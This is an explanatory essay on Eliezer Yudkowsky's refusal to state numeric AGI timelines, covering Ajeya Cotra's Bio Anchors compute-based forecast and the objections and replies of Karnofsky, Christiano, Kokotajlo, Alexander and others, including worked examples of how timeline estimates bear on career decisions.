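# Yudkowsky's refusal to give numeric AGI timelines and forecasters' objections

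## What Yudkowsky refuses to state, and what he concedes

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer on artificial intelligence and a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to keep very capable AI from causing a catastrophe. He has long argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work, is coming and is dangerous. He thinks nobody can usefully forecast when it will arrive until the date is very near, and he declines to name a year or publish probabilities for different years. Several people who share much of his worry think this is a mistake. They include Ajeya Cotra and Holden Karnofsky, who took up the question at the foundation Open Philanthropy, Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo.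 They think people can and should express even very large uncertainty in numbers.

The dispute took its present shape in 2020 and 2021. Open Philanthropy belongs to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they do the most good. It probably controlled most of the money in AI safety, so it had a practical interest in when human-level AI would arrive. In 2020 it asked Cotra to estimate the date, and she produced a 169-page report that she labelled informal. The following year MIRI arranged a series of written conversations between Yudkowsky and people who disagreed with him. In one of them, on 14 September, he and Christiano argued over Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Yudkowsky gave the fullest statement of his position on dates that December in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, which he wrote as an argument among mostly invented speakers.

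Yudkowsky wrote his opponents' lines as well as his own, which makes it easy to mistake who conceded what. One speaker is an imaginary version of the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 predicts strong AI for about 2010. (Readers objected under the post that Moravec's book put human equivalence about forty years out, near 2028.) Another, "OpenPhil", defends Cotra's report. Where OpenPhil has to explain how well the report's model fits the past, Yudkowsky left a placeholder admitting that he could not predict the answer. A third speaker, Humbali, insists that anyone who might be wrong should move towards Open Philanthropy's estimate. Yudkowsky says near the end that he had in mind one effective altruist he had recently met, and that Humbali does not represent Open Philanthropy, so refuting Humbali does not refute Cotra's report.

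### Dates, distributions and medians

In this literature, a timeline is a belief about when AGI will arrive. Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2030, another 25% for the 2030s, 30% for the three decades after that, and 20% for later or never. Together, these probabilities cover every possible date and make up her probability distribution. Its median is 2040, the year by which the chance of AGI reaches 50%. If a journalist asks for a single year and she answers "2040", she has given a point estimate, which omits her 25% chance of AGI by 2030 and her 20% chance of no AGI before 2070.

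Great uncertainty does not by itself make the median later, although many people feel that it should. A forecast with a median 50,000 years away implies something like 99% confidence that AGI will not arrive in the next thousand years, even though it seems very modest because it spreads its probability so thinly. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, even Humbali has to call that confidence excessive.

### How Cotra's report reaches a date

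Cotra's report, known as Bio Anchors, concerns transformative AI, meaning AI that affects the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The blogger Scott Alexander explained its method step by step in *Biological Anchors* (2022). The report estimates how much computation a brain performs, then how much it would take to train a neural network of that size, and then when somebody could pay for that training.

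The brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses. Each fires roughly once a second, and each firing is equivalent to perhaps one floating-point operation (FLOP), a single step of computer arithmetic. That gives 10¹⁵ operations per second, the middle of the range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ that Joe Carlsmith, another Open Philanthropy analyst, had estimated a few months earlier. Cotra assumed that engineers' designs would be somewhat less efficient than the brain, so she raised the figure tenfold, to 10¹⁶. At about ten operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside a network), that implies a network with 10¹⁵ parameters, about ten thousand times the size of GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020.

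Training such a network takes vastly more computation than running it. Cotra estimated how much by extrapolating from past machine-learning projects, and the result depended on what she called the horizon, the time a learner must wait to find out whether an action worked. A slot machine player learns the result in a second, while a company founder may wait ten years. She did not claim to know the right horizon for human-level work and tried three. She then added three estimates of a different kind: one counts the computation a single brain performs while growing up (10¹⁵ operations a second for about 10⁹ seconds), another counts everything that all animal nervous systems have computed since they first evolved, and the last treats the human genome as the network's list of parameters.

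| Anchor | Training computation (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized network, horizon of minutes | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of hours | 10³³ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
| One human childhood | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| All of animal evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| Genome as parameter count | 10³³ | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's judgement of how plausible each anchor is. They add up to 90%, and the remaining 10% isn't assigned to any anchor. The estimates span seventeen orders of magnitude.

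The last step is to convert computation into a year. A training run of 10³³ operations would have cost ten quadrillion dollars in 2020, around twenty times all the money in the world, because a dollar then bought about 10¹⁷ operations. Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. Together these make about sixteen halvings over two decades, which cuts the cost to roughly $150 billion by 2040. She expected the biggest training budgets to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, which puts them above $100 billion by 2040. On these round figures, the largest budgets would cover the run at about that time. The full model combines all six anchors, each with a wide spread, and its median is later. It gives a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052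 and almost 80% by 2100. Yudkowsky's dialogue rounds the median to 2050.

The model estimates when someone will be able to afford the computation for AGI. Treating that date as AGI's arrival date assumes that someone will then know how to build it and will choose to. AGI could also arrive sooner, by a cheaper route. Cotra herself thought that many interacting projects might be a likelier path than one giant training run. She saw reasons why the single-run date might be too late and others why it might be too early, and used it as a central estimate.

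By 2022 she had moved her own median from 2052 to about 2040. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Alexander judged that a forecast centred on the 2050s no longer looked plausible, mainly because algorithms had improved much faster than she had assumed.

### The refusal and its limits

The phrase "he refuses to give timelines" combines several questions on which Yudkowsky takes different positions. He asserts that AGI will come eventually but denies that anyone can forecast its date well. He grants that a coherent agent, one whose choices do not work against each other, has some implicit probability distribution over dates, whether or not it states one. He also admits that his own median appears to fall well before 2050.

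Yudkowsky refuses late in the dialogue, after Humbali accuses him of having shorter timelines than Open Philanthropy. He replies that he considers naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity", and that he has avoided turning his intuitions into probabilities for fear that the spoken numbers would be stupider than the intuitions. Earlier, when OpenPhil asks whether his own distribution also has a median, he answers that he has not tried "to force my brain to give me a median year". He thus says that he has not worked out a figure even in private, which outsiders cannot verify.

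Yudkowsky is confident that AGI will arrive. He counts this among the rare predictable facts about the future, because researchers keep trying and making progress, and human brains show that the problem has a solution. He thinks forecasters fail on timing because it depends on quantities that nobody knows how to measure. He does not call a valid forecast impossible, and he allows that someone at the leading edge of research may know a secret that the rest of the world does not. He would expect such a person to make bold predictions about the nearer future as well. He thinks everyone else needs a general policy that works with two years' warning or less.

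Yudkowsky concedes more than many opponents of forecasting would. He does not dispute OpenPhil's suggestion that a Bayesian, someone who treats beliefs as probabilities and revises them in light of evidence, has to get a distribution from somewhere. He says that he must have "some implicit probability distribution", and that he is acting incoherently to the extent that he does not act as if he had one. He even advises people who have looked for a sharper model without finding one to put a numerical distribution on their uncertainty, as long as they remember that it describes their own ignorance. He asks them to admit that the numbers are intuitive and not to expect them to be any good.

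Yudkowsky does hint at his timelines. He acknowledges that his outward behaviour seems to reveal "a distribution whose median seems to fall well before 2050". He mentions having credible intervals (ranges that probably contain the true date) on both sides of an "unspoken median", and he says that he nudges his timelines later because events tend to run slower than he guesses. He tells OpenPhil that, according to his own model, its distribution puts AGI too late. He also guesses that if AGI comes from a method as inefficient as gradient descent, the procedure that trains today's neural networks, it will be because the end came before anyone found a better one, which probably means before 2040 (he puts three question marks after the year).

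These remarks are a little awkward to reconcile with his claim that he has never asked himself for a median. They don't flatly contradict it, since he could push a hunch later without attaching a year to it. But he says himself that he has more in his head than "I don't know." Cotra could accept nearly all of his concessions without changing her report. Their real disagreement is over how much a stated distribution is worth and whether stating it does harm.

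### From a named year to an unspoken median

In 1999, at nineteen, Yudkowsky wrote that "the most realistic estimate for a seed AI transcendence is 2020", a seed AI being one that improves its own design until it surpasses human intelligence. He also owned a T-shirt with "Singularity 2005" spray-painted on it. He mentions the 1999 forecast in the dialogue only because Luke Muehlhauser, who read a draft, thought he ought to acknowledge it. Yudkowsky writes that the correct answer at the time was "I don't know". But he credits his younger self with being "plainly and simply wrong in a way that he noticed", whereas a dignified, wide distribution might have spared him both the embarrassment and the lesson. It is odd for him to praise this, since nobody can show that a median he keeps to himself is wrong in the same way.

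By 2006 Yudkowsky was arguing against people who use ignorance as an excuse. In *I don't know*, an edited chat transcript he posted that December, a friend asks him how many apples are on a tree that neither of them has seen. He answers 10 to 1,000. He says he would still bet one dollar to win a million that the tree had fewer than 20 apples, so he has given that outcome a real probability whether he admits it or not. "I don't know", he says, is "always something to say, not to think". The friend objects that a boss might act on a wild guess and then blame the person who made it. Yudkowsky agrees that saying "I don't know" can be a sensible way to stay out of trouble, but he calls it the political utterance, not the rational judgment.

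The 2006 post is at most a partial refutation of what Yudkowsky said in 2021. In 2006 he was objecting to the refusal to hold any odds at all, and 10 to 1,000 is a very wide answer. Someone can insist on having odds and still decline to narrow them beyond what the evidence supports. The post conflicts more with his silence about dates. In it he says that if the aim is to improve another person's picture of reality, honesty means misleading them the least and telling them the most, and that a boss who hears "I don't know" will go ahead and make a plan without the speaker's information. By that standard, withholding a date is justified only if there is reason to think the number would mislead.

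Yudkowsky was already reluctant to quantify the future when he wrote *The Weak Inside View* (2008), part of a debate with the economist Robin Hanson. He recalled there that he used to extrapolate Moore's Law, the steady growth in computing power, to the arrival of "human-equivalent hardware". He came to think that the amount of hardware needed depended on how clever the designers were. Feeling "betrayed", he limited himself to qualitative predictions from then on.

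The essay sorts problems by how people can predict them. Engineers can compute a moon rocket's path before launch because they understand each part precisely. When a problem resembles many earlier ones, people do better to look up how those turned out. When something is new and the underlying causes have changed, Yudkowsky thought that both methods fail, and that the best anyone can do is picture the causal process and draw "loose, qualitative conclusions" where the support strongly favors one side. He might say that progress should speed up at some point, but not that its doubling time should be cut in half. He admitted that this reasoning was partly a justification he had found after the fact.

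When asked in 2008 how surprised he would be if his own historical growth series failed to continue, Hanson gave a probability of between a quarter and a half. He then asked Yudkowsky to set out the analysis behind a rough timeline he had inferred from Yudkowsky's views, that hand-coded AI was likely within the next few decades.

The mathematical physicist John Baez asked Yudkowsky about timescales in an interview a few years later. Yudkowsky said he would try to answer, but first wanted to explain "why I don't think the decision should be dominated by that question". The decision was whether to work on AI or on environmental problems. *Timescales Matter*, a March 2011 LessWrong post by someone choosing a career, quoted that reply and accepted it for the choice Baez had raised, but objected that the date mattered enormously for most other choices.

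His clearest statement of the period came in 2016, when the science journalist John Horgan asked him, in *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, how he differed from the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Yudkowsky replied that the threshold that mattered was the point at which AI becomes capable of strong self-improvement. He said nobody could know whether that threshold was near or far, because nobody had a graph of progress towards it or knew where it lay. Ignorance, he added, implies "a wide credibility interval, not being certain that something is far away". Someone could give that answer and still hold a median estimate well before 2050, since an estimate is not a claim to know the date, but Yudkowsky was not willing to give Horgan one.

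## Whether the arrival date can be forecast at all

Yudkowsky argues that people can foresee an invention without being able to date it, and gives powered flight and nuclear weapons as examples. People foresaw both, but didn't predict that they would arrive in 1903 and 1945. Two years before each arrived, some people still thought it was fifty years away, and others had expected it to arrive decades earlier. Likewise, people could warn for years that a serious pandemic would come, but even in October 2019 nobody could have said that one would start in November.

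Yudkowsky chose these examples himself, and flight can also support the other side, since inventors solved the remaining problems almost as soon as they had engines as powerful as birds. His case depends mostly on a more general argument, which is roughly as follows.

1. The date depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power AGI takes at any given level of that knowledge.
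2. Forecasters can graph only the available computing power.
3. Ignorance of either of the other quantities is enough to spoil the date.
4. Biology cannot supply the missing figures, because brains and AI systems use computation in different ways.
5. An assumed steady rate of improvement in algorithms cannot supply them either, because the big savings come from new methods that nobody foresees.

The computing power that AGI requires falls as knowledge grows, while the available computing power rises. AGI becomes possible when the two meet. Moravec predicted the growth in available computing power well. He expected supercomputers to reach ten trillion operations per second by about 2010, and they did so in 2008. But nobody has a graph of how the computing power required for AGI falls over time. Yudkowsky illustrates the problem with a joke law, under which the minimum IQ needed to destroy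 the world drops by one point every eighteen months. Even if the law were known to be true, nobody could calculate the date of the catastrophe without knowing today's minimum.

### What the missing graph does to a date

Some invented numbers show how much the missing figures matter. Suppose the largest AI project today can use 10²⁴ operations and AGI needs somewhere between 10³⁰ and 10⁴², with no evidence about where in that range. Suppose also that effective computing, which is computation adjusted for algorithmic efficiency, grows tenfold every two years. Projects then reach the bottom of the range in 12 years and the top in 36, a spread of 24 years. If each order of magnitude is equally likely, every two-year step in that window has about an 8% chance of bringing AGI, and the median is 24 years away. If somebody soon finds a method that needs five orders of magnitude less computation,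 the window moves ten years earlier, to between 2 and 26 years from now.

Forecasters can point out that when growth is fast, even a large error about the requirement has little effect on the date. In this example, a thousandfold error shifts the forecast by only six years. Yudkowsky has his imaginary Moravec make the same defence, that an error of three orders of magnitude is just ten years of Moore's Law. Anyone who accepts the invented numbers should think AGI unlikely within ten years, unless a new method turns up, and likely within forty, which is much more informative than "I don't know".

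Yudkowsky can answer that the ten-year shift came from an event no one had forecast, that there might be zero or three more such methods to come, and that the range was itself a guess. The growth rate is uncertain too. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, effective compute has grown about 10.7-fold a year since 2020, while Cotra expected 3.6-fold. At tenfold a year, the 24-year window in the example shrinks to 12. The argument is therefore strong against a point estimate but much weaker against a wide distribution, provided the forecaster has some reason, such as Cotra's comparisons with biology, for choosing one range of requirements over another.

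### Whether brains are a fair comparison

Yudkowsky argues that nobody can forecast AGI by working out when computers will match the brain's computation, because brains and chips will use computation as differently as they use energy. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody concludes that AGI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, because everybody knows that brains and chips use energy in very different ways. He thinks the comparison of computation looks reasonable only because nobody knows how either a brain or the first AGI turns computation into thought. He dismisses estimates of the computation in evolution (one put it at about 10⁴³ operations) for the same reason. He says that calculating several such figures, each with wide error bars, does not help if none of them bears on the question.

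Alexander offered a comic version in *Biological Anchors*. A Victorian scientist notices that the Moon travels through space, decides that a spaceship must be as big as the Moon, extrapolates the growth of ocean liners from 1858, and gets a date of 2052. (Alexander fudged the numbers to get that date.) The scientist measured size when he needed to know about rockets. Alexander then defended Cotra against his own example. He argued that someone with enough computing power and no idea how minds work could more or less rerun evolution until it produced one. Understanding minds better therefore means finding ways to do something already possible with less computing power, and Cotra's model has a term for that.

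Karnofsky addressed the 20-watt comparison in his 23 December 2021 reply to the dialogue. He said he would be interested in a forecast based on power consumption if AI performance rose systematically with the power usefully spent on computing and there were no obviously better measure. He would also want machines to have shown insect-like abilities at about an insect's power budget, and to be starting to master vision and speech as they came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's. He thought computation met these conditions and power consumption did not.

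This is a good answer to the charge that the comparison is arbitrary, because it rests on an observed relation between computation and performance. It doesn't establish that human-level ability sits near the brain's place on the scale. For that, Alexander relied on a table by Christiano comparing evolved designs with engineered ones. The evolved designs were usually better by a few orders of magnitude, but the estimates spanned five, and some of them would have looked different a few decades earlier. Alexander took this as a reason to widen the error bars and continue with the forecast. In the example above, a difference of five orders of magnitude shifts the forecast by ten years.

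### Steady improvement or new methods

Cotra assumed that better algorithms halve the computation needed every two to three years, and Yudkowsky checked this against the past. If this held, he argued, researchers using only techniques from before 2017 should have been able to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with about twice the computation. By the same reasoning, programmers limited to the methods of 2006 should have been able to build a program that played professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times the computation of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat top human players. Techniques from before deep learning should have been able to reproduce anything AI could do in 2021 with about fifty times the computation.

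Yudkowsky thought this was plainly false. In 2007 the leading entry for the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 separate models. The team didn't train one large network instead because, according to Yudkowsky, nobody then had a standard way to get better results by using much more computation. A change in method later made this possible, and he did not think anyone outside a handful of leading researchers could have foreseen that change, let alone predicted when it would happen.

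Cotra replied in the comments under Yudkowsky's dialogue that her model does not assume techniques stay fixed. To define the computation a task requires in a given year, she imagines a team about the size of AlphaGo's starting a dedicated project that year, with two to five years to finish and as much money as it wants, even more than exists in the world. The requirement is the amount of computation the team would buy under the cheapest working plan it could devise. Since the team can invent things along the way, a test that restricts it to 2006 methods does not test her definition. Cotra thought such a team could have matched GPT a couple of years earlier with somewhat more computation, and AlphaGo several years earlier with significantly more, though she was not sure of the ratios.

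The backtests don't count against Cotra's definition, but it makes the quantity about as hard to measure as Yudkowsky says it is, because nobody can observe what a team with unlimited money would have invented in 2006. Cotra called the definition convoluted and said it was the best she could come up with after about ten hours of thought.

Christiano's figures for chess help explain why the two sides read the same history so differently. He compared Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer championship, with Stockfish 8, a much later engine. A team with the newer software could have won in 1995 while spending about 50 times less on computing than the winner did, and a team with the old software and modern hardware could have spent well over 1,000 times less. Hardware looks far more important by this measure, but software does if the target is the 2015 standard of play, because the old programs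 basically cannot reach it on any amount of hardware.

Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less computation new methods need to reach an old result. Cotra's main source, a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, found that by 2019 image classifiers needed 44 times less computation to match a 2012 system. In his backtests, Yudkowsky asks how much computation old methods would need to reach a new result, and the answer may be astronomical. His question is more relevant to anyone extrapolating from today's methods, because AGI is a new result and the more favourable measurements don't show how much computation those methods would need to reach it.

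Carl Shulman, an independent researcher with ties to both Open Philanthropy and MIRI, disputed a different premise, that forecasters can learn little from computing power, the one quantity they can graph. Computing power has grown by many orders of magnitude, he wrote, while the human labour going into AI has grown by only a few. In experiments that combined old and new software with old and new hardware, hardware tended to account for more of the progress, especially when he counted software that people could develop only because the hardware existed. On this view, knowledge depends partly on computing power, so a graph of computing power is also a rough guide to knowledge.

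Vanessa Kosoy, another commenter, asked whether the search methods of older game-playing programs could match AlphaGo, or scripted chatbots match GPT-3, with any reasonable amount of extra computation. Mark Xu replied that extra computation improves each method's results only up to a ceiling, and that new methods mostly raise the ceiling. He said researchers usually find a new method soon after the hardware for it becomes available, so progress looks smooth from a distance. Kosoy asked why the relation between computation and results should stay smooth across very different algorithms. She also noted that Xu's argument gave little support to Cotra's most heavily weighted estimates, which assume that present methods scale to the size of a brain. If those methods reach their ceiling before then, their successors may need quite different amounts of computation.

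Shulman still concluded that if the requirement could lie anywhere across many orders of magnitude, AGI is most likely to arrive while growth in spending is moving projects through those orders quickly, and that its yearly probability drops once growth slows. In the invented example, slowing growth to tenfold per decade would cut the chance in each two-year step from 8% to under 2%. A forecaster can reach this conclusion without knowing the requirement. Adam Shimi, who defended Yudkowsky at length in the comments, granted that computing power might be the next best evidence available but said that didn't make it good evidence.

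### An upper bound instead of a date

Karnofsky's main reply was that Yudkowsky had attacked a claim Cotra did not make. Her report estimates the cost of one brute-force route to AGI without assuming that anyone will take it, since a cheaper route may come first. Karnofsky described this as "bounding, not pinpointing". The result is a soft upper bound, meaning that AGI will probably, but not certainly, arrive before that date. A new method would make the bound too late but not useless. However, Cotra herself used the date as a central estimate rather than a bound.

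In the dialogue, OpenPhil asks whether the calculation provides at least a soft upper bound. Yudkowsky answers that even a soft bound assumes the brute-force route would work, which he judged "probably false". If engineers scaled the exact GPT design up to the size of a brain, he expected improvement to level off not far beyond GPT-3, at roughly what one might expect of a GPT-4. Karnofsky did not believe in the exact design either, but he thought something not too far from it, with decades of further work, was a strong contender. He therefore judged a slightly modified version of the assumption probably true.

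The evidence on this empirical question has mostly favored Karnofsky. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* Alexander found that the scaling laws, which relate computation to performance, had mostly held, and that no paradigm shift had disrupted them. The test is imperfect because later systems also gained from new techniques, such as letting a model compute for longer before it answers. Cotra also underestimated algorithmic progress, which is part of what Yudkowsky said nobody could graph.

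Kokotajlo distrusted Cotra's anchors but found a distribution useful enough to keep her framework. He replaced her six estimates with his own probabilities for how much computation AGI would need. Shimi objected that nobody had the evidence to supply these probabilities. He argued that someone who knew how to turn computation into AGI would know how to build it, and the end would then be very close. That explains why Yudkowsky expects useful forecasts only at the last moment. But it doesn't rule out bounds on the computation needed, since a person can be fairly sure that some method using a great deal of computation would suffice without knowing which method people will eventually use.

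### The record of earlier forecasts

Yudkowsky's subtitle calls biological forecasting "the trick that never works", and his leading example is Moravec. Christiano thought Yudkowsky had misread Moravec's book. He quoted a passage in which Moravec predicted that a $10 million supercomputer would have humanlike computing power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer would have it by 2030. Christiano took this to mean that AI would have large effects sometime between 2010 and 2030, with broad error bars. Kokotajlo checked the book and found that it predicted human-equivalent computing on a personal computer in forty years and machines surpassing people in every important way within fifty. Another commenter pointed out that Moravec's later work treated cheap hardware as the point when serious research could begin. Yudkowsky replied that Moravec might have revised his forecast by 1998, after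 ten more years had made the earlier version look less likely.

If Moravec's forecast was for about 2028, it has not failed. Early in 2026, Alexander described current estimates as running from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Karnofsky thought even a forecast of 2010 to 2020 was impressive for 1988, when most people ignored the subject. Shimi answered that all this missed the point, because Yudkowsky was attacking Moravec's method, and a bad method can still produce a good date. This is a fair defence of the argument but not of the subtitle, which is a claim about results. When Yudkowsky wrote, only two of the strong AI forecasts he criticises had passed their dates. One was his own teenage forecast of 2020, and the other was Moravec's, if Yudkowsky's disputed reading of it as 2010 is right.

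He also invokes Platt's law, a half-joking rule named after Charles Platt, which says that forecasts always put strong AI thirty years away. Cotra's median fits the rule, and Yudkowsky suggested that her model's adjustable parameters had left room for a psychologically comfortable answer. Matthew Barnett plotted the law as a line on a collection of past forecasts from the research group AI Impacts and at first thought it held up well for a joke. Karnofsky suspected that a fitted trend would not follow the line. Barnett then ran an ordinary regression and agreed, because the trend implied that a forecast made in 2020 should have put strong AI more than thirty years away. Very distant forecasts can pull such a trend line upwards, so he tried removing every date after 2100, a cutoff he called arbitrary. The fit improved, and the median forecast was 25 years away.

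Alexander noted in *Biological Anchors* that Moravec (as Yudkowsky reads him) and Kurzweil had each named a date 22 years ahead, while Cotra's was 32 years ahead. He thought forecasts had receded by about a year per year since 1960, though not obviously since 1980. A receding date would seriously discredit a method that kept producing it. Cotra tried to show in her report that her method would also have pointed to around 2050 in earlier years. This is the right kind of test, although Yudkowsky doubted anyone could have run it without hindsight. Kokotajlo saw Platt's law as important evidence of bias, whereas Shimi thought Yudkowsky's argument would lose nothing without it. Given the data Barnett had, Shimi's position is the safer way to defend Yudkowsky.

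Christiano objected more broadly that anyone claiming a method historically "doesn't work" needs to compare it with an alternative. He thought forecasts resembling Bio Anchors had done relatively well against the alternatives, and said he could easily change his mind given evidence about what would have done better. Oliver Habryka answered that Yudkowsky does try to point towards another way of forecasting in the dialogue, even if he does not fully get there. In Habryka's experience, good forecasters do complicated things that they cannot easily explain, and they can still usefully say that a method is bad. Christiano accepted that people may prefer an approach they cannot spell out, but still thought "never works" was an overstatement without evidence about how often the biological method had worked. Someone can show that an inference is faulty without offering an alternative, but Yudkowsky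 gave no comparison to show that biological forecasts do worse than the intuitions he relies on instead.

### Uninformative or too late

Late in the dialogue, OpenPhil points out that two of Yudkowsky's criticisms conflict and asks him to pick one. He has said that Cotra's estimate has almost nothing to do with the date of AGI, and also that it is predictably too late. If the brain-based route would work with about as much compute as she estimates, then 2050 is a soft upper bound, and her date is too late but informative. If the route might fail or need far more compute, her date is not very informative, but then AGI could just as well come after it.

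Yudkowsky admits that "there's some justice to that" and separates two claims. The first is that the estimate, taken on its own terms, "would tell us very little about AGI arrival times at ...". The second, based on his own model, is that the distribution is too late. A person can consistently believe both, but the second requires independent evidence about when AGI will arrive.

His argument about the missing graphs supports only his claim that the estimate is uninformative. His argument that the estimated date is too late is that knowledge accumulates and researchers look for the easiest way to reach the next milestone. Someone in 1960 with unlimited computing power might have had to rerun evolution to get AGI. Gradient descent has since reduced the computing power needed by about ten orders of magnitude, and he expects later methods to bring it closer to what a single brain uses. He describes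 this as a clever argument for people who insist on anchoring to biology, and does not recommend using it to calculate a year.

OpenPhil replies that the same reasoning would have led Moravec to conclude in 1988 that 2010 was too late an estimate. Yudkowsky says he gives this reply some weight, and Alexander thought it was pretty strong. New knowledge cannot increase the computation needed by a method that already works, but it can show that the assumed method would not have worked or that the estimate left out much of the computation required. Moravec estimated the computation needed to run a brain-like system but omitted the far larger amount needed to train one.

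Alexander later reconstructed the case for an earlier date as the claim that either deep learning would succeed well before the 2050s or researchers would have found something better by then. He judged this reasoning basically right in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, although the new paradigm Yudkowsky expected had not appeared. It is also coarse reasoning about dates, and Yudkowsky could not have used it if the missing graphs had left him with no information about when AGI would come.

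## Whether stating numbers improves decisions

Yudkowsky doubts numeric estimates of when AGI will arrive, and he thinks stating them usually does some harm by making people reason worse. He also believes that a sensible plan for AGI would look much the same whatever the median estimate.

### What a spoken number can do

Yudkowsky's fear that spoken probabilities would be stupider than his intuitions makes most sense as a worry about how stating a number affects later thinking. A person's hunch can reflect many things he couldn't list, but once he has written down "2040", he will tend to start his later thinking from that year. In the dialogue, Yudkowsky tells Humbali that every second spent on the estimate of evolution's computation is "making you stupider", because it keeps Humbali's attention on an irrelevant figure.

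The essay *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* gives further reasons for being reluctant to state a probability. A probability mixes things the forecaster has a model of with things he has no idea about, such as how many people will be doing original AGI research in fifteen years, and it hides the models that would be useful to others. Stating one also encourages people to copy one another's figures and form shallow alliances around them.

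A forecaster can avoid some of this by publishing the reasons along with the number, but the reasons can be dangerous too. Yudkowsky mentions mixture-of-experts, a technique for training smaller networks in pieces and combining them, and says he would not draw attention to it if he thought it promising, because he does not want AGI to come sooner. Anyone whose short timeline depends on a promising method would likewise draw attention to that method by explaining the timeline.

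He also thinks a long, careful report can do more damage than a bare guess. He argues that readers who wade through many alternative calculations will probably give the report more authority, when they should conclude that there is enough possible error to throw it out and start again. Alexander noted in *Biological Anchors* that Cotra's report was likely to affect millions of dollars in funding. Karnofsky thought the dialogue gave a misleading picture of how Open Philanthropy had presented the report. The foundation had posted it on LessWrong as a draft for comment, left it as Google documents and never pushed anyone to treat it as more than that. His correction is fair, though a draft commissioned by a large funder carries authority even when the funder presents it modestly. Participants in a later argument disagreed about how much the report had influenced effective altruists.

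In the comments under his reply, Karnofsky wrote that Cotra's report was a tool for making debates about timelines more concrete. He said it had lengthened his own timelines by showing him that some biological arguments for an early date were weaker than he had thought, and he suspected it had shortened other people's. A commenter under Yudkowsky's dialogue thought the report was most useful for persuading people who expect AGI in 2100 or later because they assume that computers must at least match biology first. If Alexander was right in 2026 that even the 2050s looked too late, Cotra's number was wrong but would still have made those readers' beliefs more accurate. Yudkowsky said in December 2025 that admitting ignorance is better than saying a lot of wrong things, but that is true only if the audience doesn't already have a worse number in mind.

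His remaining reason is mental health. He writes that thinking about AGI timelines has not been good for his own, and he worries that other people "have weaker immune systems than even my own". He offers no evidence beyond his experience. This concern is a good reason to be careful about raising the subject with an anxious friend, but a weak reason to withhold an estimate from a foundation deciding how to spend its money. He also says in public that AGI is coming and may kill everyone, which is distressing even without a date.

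### Two years of warning

Yudkowsky expects somebody to publish another biological estimate putting AGI thirty years away just two years before the end of the world. If warning comes that late, a plan that needs ten years' notice will fail whether the median forecast is 2035 or 2060, so he wants plans that work with two years' notice or less.

One reader compared the situation to being forced to play Russian roulette every Thanksgiving, with the number of bullets depending on technical and social factors that nobody fully understands. The player can try to calculate the year of his death or try to escape. The reader considered the calculation almost useless, but not entirely, because the escape plan might depend on how long the player has.

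The leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite halt to the development of the most advanced models, argued similarly in *Enough about AI timelines, we already know what we need to*. The post argues that most updates to forecasts do not matter to someone with a strong intervention, and that an intervention that depends on every small update is probably too finicky to be worth the effort. But it acknowledges that a good estimate can be worth making, and that some policies depend more on the date than a pause does.

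A government that gets two years of warning may also have had much longer to prepare. It might have twenty years to train inspectors and negotiate a treaty, but learn only in the last two that it needs both. Yudkowsky's policy is to have them ready early, but that is not enough to decide whether to fund a programme that takes fifteen years to produce anything, because the decision depends on the chance that fifteen years remain.

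### Choices that depend on the date

Kokotajlo made this reply in 2021. He said a probability distribution was important for advising people on whether to go to graduate school, or for deciding what sort of research project to take on. He thought Yudkowsky might agree, and Shimi believed Yudkowsky did. Kokotajlo thought Cotra's framework could give such a distribution even to people who, like him, replaced her anchors with their own figures. They could also add terms for a shortage of training data or for the chance of a new paradigm.

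Suppose a student can start safety work now, which will certainly do 6 units of good, or train for six years first. Training would let her do 10 units of good if AGI comes after she finishes, and none if it comes sooner. Its expected value is 10 units multiplied by the chance that AGI is more than six years away, so to choose, she only needs to judge whether that chance exceeds 60%.

| Chance that AGI is more than six years away | Expected value of training | Value of starting now | Better choice |
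|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | 6 | Train |
| 70% | 7 | 6 | Train |
| 50% | 5 | 6 | Start now |

Whether the chance is 70% or 90% doesn't affect what she should do, and Yudkowsky is right that much of the talk about timelines is over differences like this. Alex Lawsen, commenting on careers advice, observed that moving a median by two years changes the probability of AGI by any given year by only a few percentage points. A student who goes from 70% to 66% still trains. But she cannot choose sensibly without some view about which side of 60% the chance is on, and if she refuses to form one, she will still act as though she had. She also loses more from one mistake than the other, since training when the chance is really 50% loses her 1 unit and starting now when it is really 90% loses her 3.

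Published forecasts fall on both sides of this threshold. The philosopher Toby Ord reported in 2026 that Kokotajlo's distribution put about 63% on transformative AI arriving by the end of the next presidential term, in January 2033. That puts the chance of it taking more than six years well below 60%, so the student should start now. Ord put the chance of it arriving within five years at about one in five, which makes training the better choice. The two men were forecasting slightly different things, but that difference is far too small to explain the gap.

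Advice sometimes depends on when the adviser expects AGI, even if it seems not to. In a discussion of whether to do a PhD, one commenter objected to the claim that timelines should not weigh much in the decision. An adviser who says this may mean that the date makes no difference, or that he expects AGI late enough for the student to finish. In the second case, the commenter thought, the adviser should explain how his advice would change if he expected AGI earlier.

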